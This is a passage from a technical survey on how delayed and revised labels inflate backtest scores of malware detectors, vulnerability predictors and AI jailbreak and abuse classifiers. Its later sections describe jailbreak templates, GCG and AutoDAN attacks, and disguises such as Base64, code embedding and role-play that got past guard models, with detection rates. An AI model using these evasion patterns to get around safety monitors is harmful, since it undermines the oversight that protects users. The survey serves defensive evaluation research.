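Leaving out one company's vote might not be enough. *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines* (Zhu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) tracked the VirusTotal labels of 14,000 files for a year and found that antivirus companies influence one another's labels, according to *AVMiner* (2022). If one company's false alarm leads four others to flag the same file, the mistake stays in the label even after the tester removes the first company's vote.

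An AI company's classifier can similarly influence the labels used to evaluate it. If investigators see the classifier's score before they judge a conversation, they may defer to it in doubtful cases, and some of its false alarms will then count as correct. If investigators open only flagged cases, they won't find the classifier's misses. Both problems make the classifier look better than it is, and training only on labels available at the time fixes neither, because the problems are in the evaluation labels. Prati and de Faria note that manually reviewing randomly chosen cases, independent of the model's decisions, yields a representative sample. This would reveal misses among unflagged cases, but to prevent deference the company would also have to hide the score from reviewers.

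### What later studies found about drift and delay

Miller and colleagues' figures cover one linear model and malware from 2012 to 2014. Their comparison is hard to repeat because it requires old verdicts as well as old files. *Towards Accurate Labeling of Android Apps for Reliable Malware Detection* (2020) says that VirusTotal doesn't give researchers access to its scan history. VirusTotal also adds and removes antivirus products, so a labeling rule such as "four detections" doesn't stay accurate for long. Most malware studies use a single snapshot of verdicts, according to *Machine Learning (In) Security*, although the wait for usable labels can range from ten days to more than two years.

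Researchers have therefore often simulated the delay. Botacin and Gomes divided the DREBIN apps into 250 consecutive batches of 500 and retrained a detector whenever a monitoring program signalled drift. They measured *exposure*, which counts each malicious app once for every batch period it remains undetected. When true labels arrived 81 periods late, exposure was 50% higher than with immediate labels. With even longer delays, retraining no longer helped. In another simulation, they limited how many apps the sandbox could analyse in each period, and exposure rose by up to 75%.

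These percentages are not comparable with Miller and colleagues' 19 points, because exposure accumulates over time and a batch period has no fixed length in days. Labels in the simulation also arrive late but correct, whereas Miller and colleagues' detector learned from wrong labels until the correct ones arrived. Wrong labels may do more damage than missing ones, since a detector trained on them learns to let similar files through.

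Botacin and Gomes reduced the effect of the delay with *pseudo-labels*, which a second classifier assigns for use until the true labels arrive. Pseudo-labels removed almost all the effect of short delays, but less of the effect of long ones. *ADAPT* (2025) also uses a model's own predictions as provisional labels, and cites sandbox analysis queues as one reason true labels come late. Pseudo-labels are legitimate in a backtest because the developer could have had them at the time.

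Other studies test how many true labels a detector needs. In *Towards Online Malware Detection using Process Resource Utilization Metrics* (2026), accuracy was about 65% when roughly half of the malware in the training data was labelled as malware, and about 75% when 90% was. The labelled malware was chosen at random, which probably understates the problem, since the malware that analysts miss tends to be well disguised. *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (2026) reports that Android and Windows detectors performed nearly as well with 10% of the labels as with all of them, provided that the developer chose the right files to label.

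Miller and colleagues simulated expert reviewers by revealing the gold labels of a few files early, choosing files that no antivirus product had flagged but that their detector found suspicious. With an average of 80 reviews a day, detection at a 0.5% false positive rate rose from 72% to 89%, nearly the score with full hindsight. It was 82% with less reliable reviewers, who recognised 90% of malicious files and mislabelled 5% of harmless ones as malicious. A company can therefore achieve much of the performance that seems inflated in a backtest if it pays for the right labels early. A backtest that assumes labels are free and instant leaves out the cost of those reviews.

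Recent datasets put the files in date order but can still contain late labels. Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) collected 3.2 million files between September 2023 and December 2024 for *EMBER2024*. They trained a detector on the first 52 weeks and tested it on the following 12. It found 94.48% of malicious files at a 1% false positive rate. To count as harmless, a file had to pass a rescan at least 30 days after it first appeared. Harmless files from the last 30 days of training were therefore labelled after the test period began, so a detector built on the first day of the test couldn't have used those labels. Joyce and colleagues didn't measure how much this raises the score. The effect may be small, because it involves only part of a year's training data and because they kept many of the most deceptive files out of both training and testing.

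Those files form a separate "challenge set" of 6,315 malicious files that no antivirus product flagged at first. They are the nearest equivalent to chatbot requests that look innocent until someone investigates. The detector's AUC was 0.997 in the ordinary test and 0.954 when the challenge files were the malicious cases. The area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all thresholds, fell from 0.997 to 0.572. This second drop exaggerates the difference in difficulty because malicious files made up half of the ordinary test but only about 2% of the challenge test. Still, the high score in the ordinary test is a poor guide to how the detector performs on files whose first label was wrong.

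The labelling rule and the sampling date can also change a score. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) compared two Android datasets that cover the same years and follow all of *TESSERACT*'s rules. Five detectors all scored higher on the dataset that counts an app as malware only if at least 15 antivirus products flag it than on the one that requires 4. Chow and colleagues suspect that the stricter rule selects malware that is easier to detect. *LAMDA* (2025) found only minor differences when it raised the number of required detections in steps up to 13, and attributes the decline of detectors over time mainly to drift. This doesn't contradict Miller and colleagues, because *LAMDA* varied the number of detections, not the date of the verdicts.

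Chow and colleagues also rebuilt one of the datasets twice from AndroZoo, a public archive of Android apps, using its contents as of 2019 and as of 2025. Both versions cover apps dated 2014 to 2018, but they contain different malware because old apps kept being added to the archive. The test cases therefore depend on when the dataset is built. For 2017 and 2018, the later version has more malware from families already in the training data, which probably makes the test easier.

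Interest in these problems has grown, but *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) finds that drift in malware still gets less attention than it deserves. More broadly, *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) reports that the standard test in learning from data streams still assumes that each label arrives immediately. That study instead keeps each case in a queue until its label is due, and scores the prediction made when the case arrived.

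### How far the result carries to AI misuse

Miller and colleagues' explanation of the inflation requires that early labels miss a good deal of harm, that similar cases soon follow the first one, and that the developer trains on recent cases. All three can hold for AI misuse. An attacker who finds a working disguise will probably reuse it in later conversations, perhaps from several accounts. If a developer runs a backtest of March and trains the classifier on the first of these conversations with a label that investigators assigned only in June, the classifier will recognise the later ones.

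Delayed labels also matter outside malware detection. *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* (2024), a study of fraud detection, notes that most research on data streams assumes immediate labels. It cites an experiment in which a delay of 1,000 cases considerably reduced the performance of two common methods.

The effect is likely to be smaller in some safety classifiers, however. A malicious program contains the instructions that do the damage, so a detector can learn from a corrected label. The text of a conversation may contain no such evidence. The script that lists outdated mail servers is the same whether an administrator or an attacker asks for it, and only the later break-ins reveal the difference. If a classifier is given only the text, training on the June label will mostly teach it to flag administrators. At a fixed false positive rate, that could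 leave recall unchanged or even reduce it. A classifier that uses the whole history of an account can learn more from the correction, so hindsight could raise its score more.

The effect also depends on how the developer trains the classifier. Miller and colleagues' detector learned every week from new files and whatever labels came with them. A developer may instead train a classifier once, on prompts written for training whose labels never change. Such a classifier has hardly any late labels to learn from, so its score is more likely to mislead because attacks change over time, as jailbreaks do, than because of late labels.

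Late labels are also scarcer for AI conversations than for malware. Antivirus companies keep examining old files, and Miller and colleagues were able to have files rescanned automatically at the end. Investigators usually review an old conversation again only if something draws their attention to it. With few corrected labels in the training data, look-ahead inflation may be small. But the labels used to score the classifier are also rarely corrected, so misuse that nobody investigates stays recorded as harmless. A small gap between training with early and with late labels could therefore mean either that corrected labels give the classifier little advantage or that the company has corrected too few labels to show one.

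## Predicting software vulnerabilities before they are discovered

A security flaw in a program can stay unknown for years, whereas antivirus companies often correct a wrong verdict within months. A *vulnerability predictor* estimates which source files contain such a flaw, so that reviewers can check those files first. Developers train it on earlier releases of the same program and take the labels from public records such as the US National Vulnerability Database. A file with an undiscovered flaw has no entry in these records, so developers label it clean.

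One flaw can produce many wrong labels, because it stays in every version of the code until someone fixes it. *Are Latent Vulnerabilities Hidden Gems for Software Vulnerability Prediction?* (2024) traces a flawed function that a well-known dataset lists as non-vulnerable. The same vulnerable line appeared in 258 distinct versions of the code between the change that introduced the flaw and the one that fixed it.

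For ordinary software bugs, researchers often wait a fixed time before labeling a change clean. *Detecting Concept Drift for the reliability prediction of Software Defects* (2023) cites earlier work in which bugs took between one day and more than 11 years to surface, with medians mostly near or below 90 days. The same earlier work found that a 90-day wait was a good compromise. Some changes will still be wrongly labeled clean after the wait, and *IRJIT* (2022), a study of bug prediction, describes how they are relabeled when their bugs appear. A 90-day wait would probably work less well for security flaws, most of which are discovered long after they enter the code.

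### The perfect-labelling assumption

Many studies of vulnerability prediction ignored the delay between a flaw's introduction and its discovery. Jimenez, Rwemalika and colleagues (2019), in *The Importance of Accounting for Real-World Labelling When Predicting Software Vulnerabilities*, criticised what they call the *perfect-labelling assumption*, that every flaw known when the researchers collect their data was also known at every earlier date. Under this assumption, if a flaw entered a program in 2014 and was found in 2017, a predictor supposedly built in 2015 would train on the affected file with the label "vulnerable".

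Studies in this field often report the *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC). Let TP be the number of vulnerable files that the predictor flags and FN the number it misses, and let FP be the number of clean files that it flags and TN the number it leaves alone. Then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

On this measure, a perfect predictor scores 1, guessing scores 0, and a predictor that is always wrong scores −1. It suits this task because vulnerable files are rare. They make up about 3% of files in the Linux kernel, so a predictor that labeled every file clean would be right about 97% of the time but would find none of the vulnerable ones.

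When Jimenez and colleagues trained predictors only on labels available at the time, the mean MCC was 0.08 for Linux, 0.22 for the encryption library OpenSSL and 0.10 for the network analyser Wireshark, all much closer to guessing (0) than to a perfect score (1).

Garg, Degiovanni and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from what we know*, tested eight predictors on the same three programs with both kinds of labels. They trained each predictor on one release and tested it on the next, for 53 pairs of releases. Jimenez is a co-author, and the study uses the test software from the 2019 paper. In one setting, the training labels included every flaw in the dataset; in the other, only flaws that developers had fixed before the next release came out. Garg and colleagues say this date limit applied only to the training labels, so the difference between the two settings is almost entirely look-ahead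 inflation.

| Predictor | MCC, late training labels | MCC, training labels available at release | Recall, late training labels | Recall, training labels available at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software metrics | 0.49 | 0.06 | 32% | 2% |
| Imports | 0.46 | 0.06 | 30% | 2% |
| Function calls | 0.52 | 0.07 | 36% | 3% |
| Text mining | 0.52 | 0.06 | 36% | 2% |
| Devign | 0.33 | 0.13 | 19% | 18% |
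| LSTM | 0.25 | 0.16 | 92% | 83% |
| LSTM-RF | 0.47 | 0.29 | 32% | 21% |
| TROVON | 0.74 | 0.39 | 84% | 58% |

The first four predictors use simple properties of a file, such as its complexity, the libraries it imports or the words in its code. The others use neural networks, and Garg and colleagues designed one of them, TROVON. The four simple predictors lost 0.40 to 0.46 points of MCC, almost their whole score.

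The loss is so large because most of the test files are also in the training set. About 70% of Linux files don't change from one release to the next. If a flaw is still present in the next release, nobody had fixed it by the release date, so the realistic training set labels its file clean, while the test set labels the same file vulnerable. With late labels, both sets label the file vulnerable, and the predictor only has to memorize it.

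Garg and colleagues' results with late labels support this explanation for some of the predictors. On Linux, the software-metrics predictor identified 48% of the vulnerable files that were in its training data, but only 9% of those that weren't. For LSTM, the figures were 97% and 26%. The function-calls predictor did about equally well on both kinds of file (59% and 56%), so memory can't be the only explanation.

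A real development team might lose less than the table suggests. It could train on flaws fixed over the program's whole history, whereas these predictors learned from a single release. It would also know about some flaws it hadn't yet fixed, which the realistic setting treats as unknown.

TROVON avoids some of the wrong labels by training only on files that somebody has repaired. It compares each flawed function with its corrected version and ignores files with no reported flaw. It kept about half of its MCC, while the simple predictors kept about an eighth, but its scores are hard to compare with theirs. If between 3% and 9% of the test files were vulnerable, as in these three programs, a precision of 0.91 and a recall of 0.84 would give an MCC of about 0.87. The reported MCC of 0.74 suggests that TROVON's test set contained a much larger share of vulnerable files. The idea is still worth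 trying on safety classifiers. Developers could train them on conversations that somebody has investigated and leave out those labelled harmless only because nobody checked them.

### When a correct warning counts as a false alarm

*An Empirical Study on the Performance of Vulnerability Prediction Models* (Sellitto, Sheykina and colleagues, 2023) follows up the 2019 paper with two web applications, the database tool PHPMyAdmin and the teaching platform Moodle. The data cover 95 releases of PHPMyAdmin, with 75 known vulnerabilities, and 71 releases of Moodle, with 51. The predictor is a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, using twelve measures of each file's size and complexity.

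The researchers tested the predictor at three levels of realism. The least realistic test was cross-validation, which mixed files from all releases and used every label in the dataset. In the second test, they trained the predictor on three consecutive releases and tested it on the next one, still using every label. In the most realistic test, they kept this order but counted a file as vulnerable only if its flaw had been published before the test version's release date.

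In cross-validation the MCC was 0.85 for PHPMyAdmin and 0.79 for Moodle. It rose to 0.98 and 0.99 when Sellitto and colleagues added synthetic vulnerable files to balance the data, but those two scores are weak evidence of performance in real use. The test data must have contained synthetic files too, because the predictor flagged more than half of the test files with a precision of 0.99, although only 5.9% of PHPMyAdmin files and 0.7% of Moodle files are vulnerable.

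When the data were left unbalanced, putting the releases in time order gave slightly better scores than cross-validation. This resembles the malware result, where time order alone lowered scores by at most one point. When Sellitto and colleagues limited the labels to what was known at release, the scores fell and varied much more from release to release, and some MCC values were negative.

Look-ahead inflation does not explain this whole fall, because Sellitto and colleagues applied the date limit to the test labels as well as the training labels. If the predictor flags a file in a 2014 release and somebody finds a flaw there in 2017, the warning was correct, and the tool is meant to find such flaws. But the test counts the warning as a false alarm because nobody knew about the flaw in 2014.

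The date limit also changes which files the predictor is supposed to find. A file in the new release counts as vulnerable only if its flaw was already public and the developers shipped it anyway, so nobody needs a predictor to find such files. Sellitto and colleagues wanted to reproduce the position of a developer who has no other labels on release day. Their test shows what score that developer could have calculated that day, but not how many hidden flaws the predictor had found.

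In the earlier notation, t is the release date and T is the date the researchers collected the labels. The difference between the second and third tests is S(T,T) − S(t,t), which is the sum of look-ahead inflation and the label-revision effect. A hypothetical release shows how much the two can differ. It has 1,000 files, of which 50 contain a flaw. Ten of these flaws are public at release, and the other 40 become public later. A predictor built with the labels available at release flags 6 of the 10 files with public flaws, 18 of the 40 files whose flaws become public later, and 6 clean files.

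Of the classifier's 30 warnings, 6 are correct according to the labels available at the time, which gives a precision of 20% and an MCC of 0.34. According to the late labels, 24 are correct, so precision is 80% and the MCC is 0.61. Suppose that a version built with late labels flags 36 of the 50 flawed files and the same 6 clean ones, for an MCC of 0.78. Under Sellitto and colleagues' design, the MCC would fall from 0.78 to 0.34. Look-ahead inflation accounts for 0.17 of this drop, and the remaining 0.27 comes from marking correct warnings as wrong.

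The 2019 results may contain the same error, depending on which labels Jimenez and colleagues used for marking. This remains unclear because later descriptions of their method differ. Garg and colleagues mention only a limit on training labels. Sellitto and colleagues also attribute the low 2019 scores to predictors trained on the labels available at the time, but they credit Jimenez and colleagues with the advice to limit the labels of both the training and test sets. The question matters less because early training labels can push scores that low without any change to the marking. The simple predictors in Garg and colleagues' study scored only 0.06 or 0.07 on the same three programs.

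Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) kept training separate from evaluation in *One Strategy Does Not Fit All*. They produced 28 training sets by labelling the history of Linux and OpenSSL in different ways, then tested every predictor against one curated benchmark, so any difference in score must come from the training data. They also showed that a late label can be wrong. Researchers usually start from the change that repaired a flaw and trace the affected lines back to the change that introduced it. For one OpenSSL flaw reported in 2024, two standard tracing methods led to different changes, so they would also give different answers about which older versions were vulnerable.

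In *VulValidate*, Zhang and Chen (2026) instead kept the detectors fixed and changed the labels used to score them. They had AI agents try to trigger the reported flaw in 35,849 functions labelled vulnerable in three datasets. The agents confirmed 57% of the labels and corrected 19%, and most of the rest stayed undecided. Scoring against the corrected data lowered the F1 score of all five detectors, by 0.04 to 0.27 on one dataset and by 0.05 to 0.09 on another. Retraining on the corrected labels raised F1 for four of the five on each dataset.

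These corrections removed false reports of flaws but didn't add flaws discovered late, so correcting the labels for hidden vulnerabilities might not change the results in the same direction. Zhang and Chen also dropped duplicates and undecided cases, so part of the fall may come from testing on a different set of functions. Even so, a developer who had changed the labels used for training and scoring together would have seen only the net result of a fall and a partial recovery.

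### A larger collapse with a different cause

The largest fall in measured performance in this field came from a broader test set and had little to do with late labels. In *Toward Realistic Evaluations of Just-In-Time Vulnerability Prediction*, Nguyen, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) examined predictors that assess each commit, a recorded change to the code, as it arrives. Earlier studies had tested such predictors only on commits that introduced or fixed a flaw. When Nguyen and colleagues added ordinary commits, which do neither, the average area under the precision-recall curve on Linux fell from 0.805 to 0.016.

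Both tests used labels traced back from flaws that were later fixed, without limiting them to what was known at the time, so late labels can't explain the fall. Nguyen and colleagues attribute it mainly to the rarity of flaws in realistic data, and their counts support this. A predictor that ranks commits at random gets an area roughly equal to the share of commits that introduce a flaw. In the Linux test data, that share is 35% (922 of 2,613) if only flaw-related commits are included and 0.6% (922 of 157,961) if all commits are. The average score was a little over twice the chance level in the first test and nearly three times in the second.

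The predictors got worse at ranking commits, but by much less than a reader would infer from the headline figure. AUC, which doesn't depend on how common flaws are, fell from 0.853 to 0.641. Part of that fall comes from two neural predictors that did no better than guessing after training on the full data. Ordinary commits may also be harder than repairs to tell apart from dangerous ones.

One of the predictors, VCCFinder, has look-ahead bias in its inputs, which include how often developers change a commit's files after it arrives and how many different developers do so. VCCFinder still scored only 0.013 on the full Linux data, slightly below the average, so information from the future doesn't guarantee a good score.

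A safety classifier's precision can drop sharply in the same way when its developer moves from a test set that is half attacks to ordinary traffic. The developer should therefore check recall and the false positive rate before attributing the drop to late labels.

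## Jailbreak detectors tested over ten months

Jailbreaks are prompts meant to make a model ignore its safety training. They are often recognisable from their wording, so their labels don't usually have to wait for an investigation, as labels for malware and hidden software flaws often do. But attackers keep inventing new wordings, and a detector trained on old jailbreaks may miss new ones. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) studied this drift by testing detectors on ten months of prompts from 2023, and one of its comparisons also gives an estimate of look-ahead inflation.

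The data consist of about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December. The team trained a detector on the first month and then left it unchanged. It missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, its overall recall was 95.8%. The team also retrained the detector every week, once with correct labels and once with the detector's own labels. Recall was 99.7% both times. Drift therefore lowered recall by about four points, give or take two, and look-ahead inflation appears to be zero, compared with 19 points for Miller and colleagues' malware detector.

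### Learning from its own labels

In *self-training*, a classifier learns from labels it has assigned itself. Piet and colleagues began with a detector trained on a month of correctly labelled prompts. It labelled the next week's prompts, and the team added them to the training set as if every label were right. They trained a new detector on the larger set, used it to label the following week's prompts, and continued this way to December, with no human labels after the first month.

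A detector can learn from prompts it already flags, because a new jailbreak may combine familiar phrases with unfamiliar ones. The detector flags the prompt because of the familiar phrases, and retraining on its own labels then teaches it the unfamiliar ones, which may be all that the next jailbreak contains. The method works as long as each change is small. If an attack contains nothing familiar, the detector labels it harmless and the next version learns to let it through.

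The version with correct labels assumes that people label every prompt within a week and never make a mistake. Piet and colleagues call this infeasible and use the version's score, S(T,T), as an upper limit. Like the pseudo-labels in malware detection, the self-assigned labels were available at the time, so the score of the self-trained version can stand for S(t,T). Both versions are scored against the same labels, so the difference between their scores is the look-ahead inflation. This difference could hardly have been large, because a recall of 99.7% leaves about a dozen missed jailbreaks in the whole dataset, and training on correct labels could improve on that very little.

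However, the comparison starts only after the first month. Both versions learned from first-month labels that the researchers checked long afterwards, so we can't tell from the tie how much worse a detector would have performed if it had started with the labels available in March 2023.

The tie also depends on a favorable initial setup. The team repeated the experiment with only one week of initial labels, with less frequent retraining and with weaker models, including TinyLlama, which is about a third of the size of the main model. In the "final layer only" version, the team trained only a small classifier on top of the main model.

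| Detector | Initial labels | Retraining | False positive rate | Recall, no retraining | Recall, own labels | Recall, correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | One month | Weekly | 0.1% | 95.8% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Main model | One week | Weekly | 0.3% | 95.5% | 97.3% | 99.8% |
| Main model | One week | Monthly | 0.3% | 95.5% | 95.6% | 99.8% |
| Main model | One week | Every two months | 0.3% | 95.5% | 95.5% | 99.6% |
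| TinyLlama | One month | Weekly | 1% | 93.5% | 94.6% | 99.7% |
| Final layer only | One month | Weekly | 1% | 96.4% | 95.6% | 99.9% |

In every row but the first, recall was 2.5 to 5.1 points higher with correct labels than with the detector's own labels. A developer who backtested the TinyLlama detector with correct labels would report a recall of 99.7%, but the detector could have reached only 94.6% by self-training. The team ran each of these variants once, so the exact gaps are uncertain, though all are in the same direction. The gaps probably overstate the inflation for a company that can afford some human labelling, because its detector's recall would fall between the last two columns.

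The row for retraining every two months is also a rough test of label delay, because correct labels reached the detector up to two months late. Recall was only 0.2 points lower than with weekly retraining. Miller and colleagues' malware detector lost far more to delay, but it learned from wrong labels until the correct ones arrived, while the jailbreak detector learned nothing new between retrainings.

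### Why these jailbreaks were easy to follow

Piet and colleagues studied *universal* jailbreaks, which combine a reusable template with a harmful question that the attacker can change. Most of the jailbreaks in the data use templates from JailbreakChat, a website where users posted templates and voted on them. The researchers recovered 76 templates from 188 archived copies of the site and used them to generate 3,000 prompts, each with a different harmful question. No prompt used two of the templates, so the others appear about 40 times each on average.

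Such heavy reuse of templates makes the test easier. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) shows how large the effect can be in a related task, detecting instructions that an attacker slips into a model's input. Accuracy was 100% when a random split put prompts from the same templates in both training and test data, and 75.5% when most test attacks belonged to types withheld from training. The time order in the jailbreak data prevents the worst of this overlap, because the detector can't train on a template before it first appears. But once a template has been around for a week, most of its later appearances test only whether the detector recognises it with a new question attached. Recall computed from each template's first week would be a harder test of drift.

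The researchers also simulated the popularity of each template. They drew ten jailbreaks for each day, and each draw had an even chance of imitating a novice or an experienced user. Novices pick a template with a probability proportional to its net votes (upvotes minus downvotes), while experienced users pick one in proportion to how fast its net votes are rising. The researchers also dated each template to the day its net votes peaked and ignored its earlier history. Nobody could have known on that day that it was the peak, so the choice of test cases uses later information even though the detector never receives it. The rule also leaves out the weeks when a new jailbreak has few users, which is when it would first reach a real detector. It is hard to say whether this raises or lowers the score.

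About 900 further jailbreaks have real dates. They come from JailbreakHub, a collection of prompts from forums such as Reddit and Discord. Piet and colleagues found its labels unreliable and, after removing duplicates, kept about a third of the 2,674 prompts it lists as jailbreaks. Many of the rest were stories written to obtain one particular explicit reply, which don't count as universal jailbreaks. The new labels therefore reflect a narrower definition as well as corrected mistakes. The researchers assume that a prompt's correct label never changes and score every detector against their final labels, so the experiment doesn't estimate the label-revision effect.

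The harmless prompts come from a different source, WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot. A detector could therefore score well by distinguishing the sources. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, found this problem in classifiers trained on 18 collections of harmful and harmless prompts. For one model, AUC fell from 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation to 0.912 when Fomin withheld a whole collection from training. Across four models, the gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. Eleven of the collections were entirely harmful or entirely harmless, so a classifier could often label a prompt correctly by recognising its source.

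The detector in the ten-month test might likewise have learned to recognise WildChat, or to flag any prompt with an openly harmful question. New templates would then have barely reduced its accuracy, and its own labels would have been nearly perfect. But its results on GCG and AutoDAN, two methods that automatically search for text that gets a model to comply, count against this explanation. When the researchers attached such text to harmful questions, the self-trained detector flagged only 12% of the GCG prompts and 9% of the AutoDAN prompts. A detector that merely looked for harmful questions would have caught most of them.

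A more likely reason for the slow drift is that people who write jailbreaks by hand borrow from one another. In *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025) sorted jailbreaks, mainly from the JailbreakHub collection, by strategy, such as role-play or an appeal to ethics. Their best classifier missed 1.7% of jailbreaks after training on a random sample. When they withheld one strategy at a time from training, the classifier missed between 0% and 8% of the jailbreaks that used the withheld strategy. The miss rates for withheld strategies may be slightly too low, because a model with a reported accuracy of just over 80% assigned most of the strategy labels, so some jailbreaks of the withheld kind probably stayed in the training data.

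### A base model from after the attacks

The main detector is a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.2, which didn't exist in 2023. Meta announced the model on 25 September 2024 in *Llama 3.2* (2024). NVIDIA's *llama 3.2 3b for Nv IGI SDK* gives its pretraining cutoff as December 2023, the last month of the jailbreak data. The jailbreak templates were on public websites by then, so the base model may recall them as the trading models recalled share prices, although nobody has shown that it does.

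Comparisons between versions of the main detector could be biased even though they all share this base model. Any knowledge of later jailbreaks could have helped the unchanged detector in December, which would make drift look slower. It could also have made the self-assigned labels more accurate, which would make correct labels look less valuable. Both the drift and the benefit of correct labels might have been larger with a base model from early 2023. The TinyLlama results can't show whether this is so, because TinyLlama is smaller as well as trained on different text.

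Exposure to an attack doesn't always help a detector. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) examined PIGuard, a prompt-injection detector with public training data. Those data included 53 of 62 attacks from one benchmark, but only as short standalone prompts. When Liu placed all 62 attacks inside the kind of records that an AI agent gets back from its software tools, PIGuard detected 52.1% of those it had trained on and 55.8% of the others. PIGuard did much better when the form of the text matched its training data. It had trained on 1,116 full examples from another benchmark, BIPIA, and at a 1% false positive rate it caught 95.1% of new attacks there, compared with 2.1% on AgentDojo, a benchmark for AI agents. Jailbreak templates circulate online in much the same form in which people use them, so exposure during pretraining may matter more for the jailbreak detector than exposure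 to short prompts did for PIGuard.

The false positive rate of 0.1% also needs care, because it allows only about 20 false alarms among the 19,650 harmless prompts. To look for jailbreaks among these prompts, the researchers ran them through another model, checked by hand the 1,200 that produced a toxic reply, and found 54. If the check had missed a couple of dozen more and the detector had flagged them, they would have accounted for all the false alarms allowed. The detector's high recall suggests that the check missed few.

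A threshold set on the test cases favours the detector, as in the malware tests, and one set in advance may work less well on live traffic. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) set a threshold so that a detector called MTK would flag 5% of the harmless prompts in a curated collection. On harmless prompts from real users, MTK flagged between 12% and 27%, depending on the language model whose internal signals it read. A detector that needs a stricter threshold on live traffic to limit false alarms will catch fewer attacks than its test score suggests, even if every training label was available in time.

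### Attacks that the detector has never seen

Drift was slow in the 2023 data, but other studies found much larger losses when the attacks changed abruptly. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested Meta's LlamaGuard on 100 harmful requests in plain English, and it flagged 72%. They then disguised the same requests in three ways that were absent from LlamaGuard's training. It flagged 50% of the requests inside a role-play template, 20% of those embedded in computer code and 12% of those written in Base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits. The requests and their labels stayed the same, so the disguises caused the whole loss. These disguises were learnable, though some others might be hard to detect at any date. A guard that Yang and colleagues designed to keep updating reached its best detection rate after a median of two updates.

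Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, compared ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 newly written ones. Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones, and the smallest fall for any model was 6.5 points. Accuracy is a poor measure here because all but 10 of the new prompts are harmful, while more than a third of the public ones are harmless. A guard that rarely flags anything will therefore score lower on the new set even if the attacks are familiar.

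The reported totals allow a rough correction for the mix of prompts. LlamaGuard-3-8B lost 26 points of accuracy, but it caught about 22% of the harmful public prompts and between 19% and 27% of the harmful new ones, so nearly all of its loss comes from the mix. Qwen3Guard-8B's recall did fall, from about 90% to about a third. It may have been trained on the public prompts, but Young says the data can't prove this. The new prompts are also a different kind of attack, with harmful requests presented as ordinary business or research.

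These tests give each guard new attacks without changing any training labels, so late labels don't contribute to the losses. Late labels matter when a developer retrains the guard and then tests it on the period before the new attacks were understood. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that the security company Sangfor deployed on 30 March 2026. Over the next three months, the company found six kinds of harmful request that were getting past it, including requests rewritten in classical Chinese and requests for help with gambling.

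On test sets built mostly from real traffic, the March guard had F1 scores between 0.22 and 0.84 for these six threats. On six general benchmarks it scored between 0.77 and 0.94. The company retrained it after each discovery, and the final version scored between 0.96 and 0.99 on all six threats. The March guard did better overall than its scores on these threats suggest, because the company picked threats that the guard had failed to handle. Some of the failures were false positives. The March guard flagged 97% of harmful role-play requests, but it also flagged 67% of harmless ones.

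If Sangfor replayed that spring's traffic through the final guard, it would get scores of 0.96 or more for threats that its March guard had handled far worse. This gap would combine the effects of novelty and late labels, because the final guard had both examples of the new attacks to learn from and the right labels for them. To separate the two effects, Sangfor would need a third guard, retrained on the same traffic with the labels on record at the time. Many of those labels would have been "harmless", because the guard in service had let the requests through. If the third guard did as well as the final one, new examples alone would explain the gap. If it did no better than the March guard, the gap would come from the corrected labels. Piet and colleagues had all three kinds of detector, so their data can separate the two effects.

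The results also suggest that late labels are likely to inflate a score most for the most unfamiliar attacks, provided that those attacks recur often enough for the detector to learn from correctly labelled examples. The detector's own labels were enough when new jailbreaks resembled old ones. They would have been nearly useless for GCG and AutoDAN, since a detector that flags about a tenth of such prompts would label the rest harmless and train on those errors. A backtest that supplied the correct labels would then produce a far higher score than a developer could have achieved by self-training.

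A company can reduce the problem by finding new attacks sooner. Ming and colleagues report that Sangfor's system needs 16 to 24 hours to adapt to a new threat, but this excludes the time before staff begin to confirm the threat, when it goes unnoticed. Piet and colleagues built a monitor that could shorten this unnoticed period by looking at what a prompt does. When a chatbot gives a harmful reply, the monitor separates the template from the question, tries the template with ten other harmful questions and counts the kinds of harm in the replies. If there are at least five, it labels the template a jailbreak. The monitor flagged 59% of the GCG prompts and 40% of the AutoDAN prompts, several times as many as the self-trained detector. It needs the chatbot's reply, so it can't block the first attack, but it can supply a label without waiting for an investigation.

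In *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026) look for new attacks in a stream of prompts already suspected of being attacks. Their method compares the last ten prompts with each known type of attack and raises an alarm if none fits for three steps in a row. The researchers use no labels for whether an attack succeeded, because none exist when the prompt arrives, and they set the alarm threshold using only known attacks. The method detected 46% of unseen attack sources, and a version that uses the whole history of the stream detected 65%.

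## Finding abusive accounts when investigations take weeks

A single message from an abusive account often looks harmless, so a provider may have to judge the account by weeks of behaviour, and investigators may need weeks more to confirm the judgement. Late labels could therefore matter more for detecting abusive accounts than for detecting jailbreaks. But no provider appears to have published a test like Miller and colleagues' malware study, which compared a detector trained on early labels with the same detector trained on late ones.

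The best substitute is a simulation. In *Inference-Layer Security*, Lee (2026) simulated a provider and its users, then trained a detector on the kind of flawed labels a provider would have. The detector scored 0.993 out of 1 against perfect labels and 0.313 against the flawed ones. Both scores are for the same detector, so the gap is a label-revision effect, not look-ahead inflation. Training on perfect labels could have raised the 0.993 by at most 0.007.

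### How a provider labels an account

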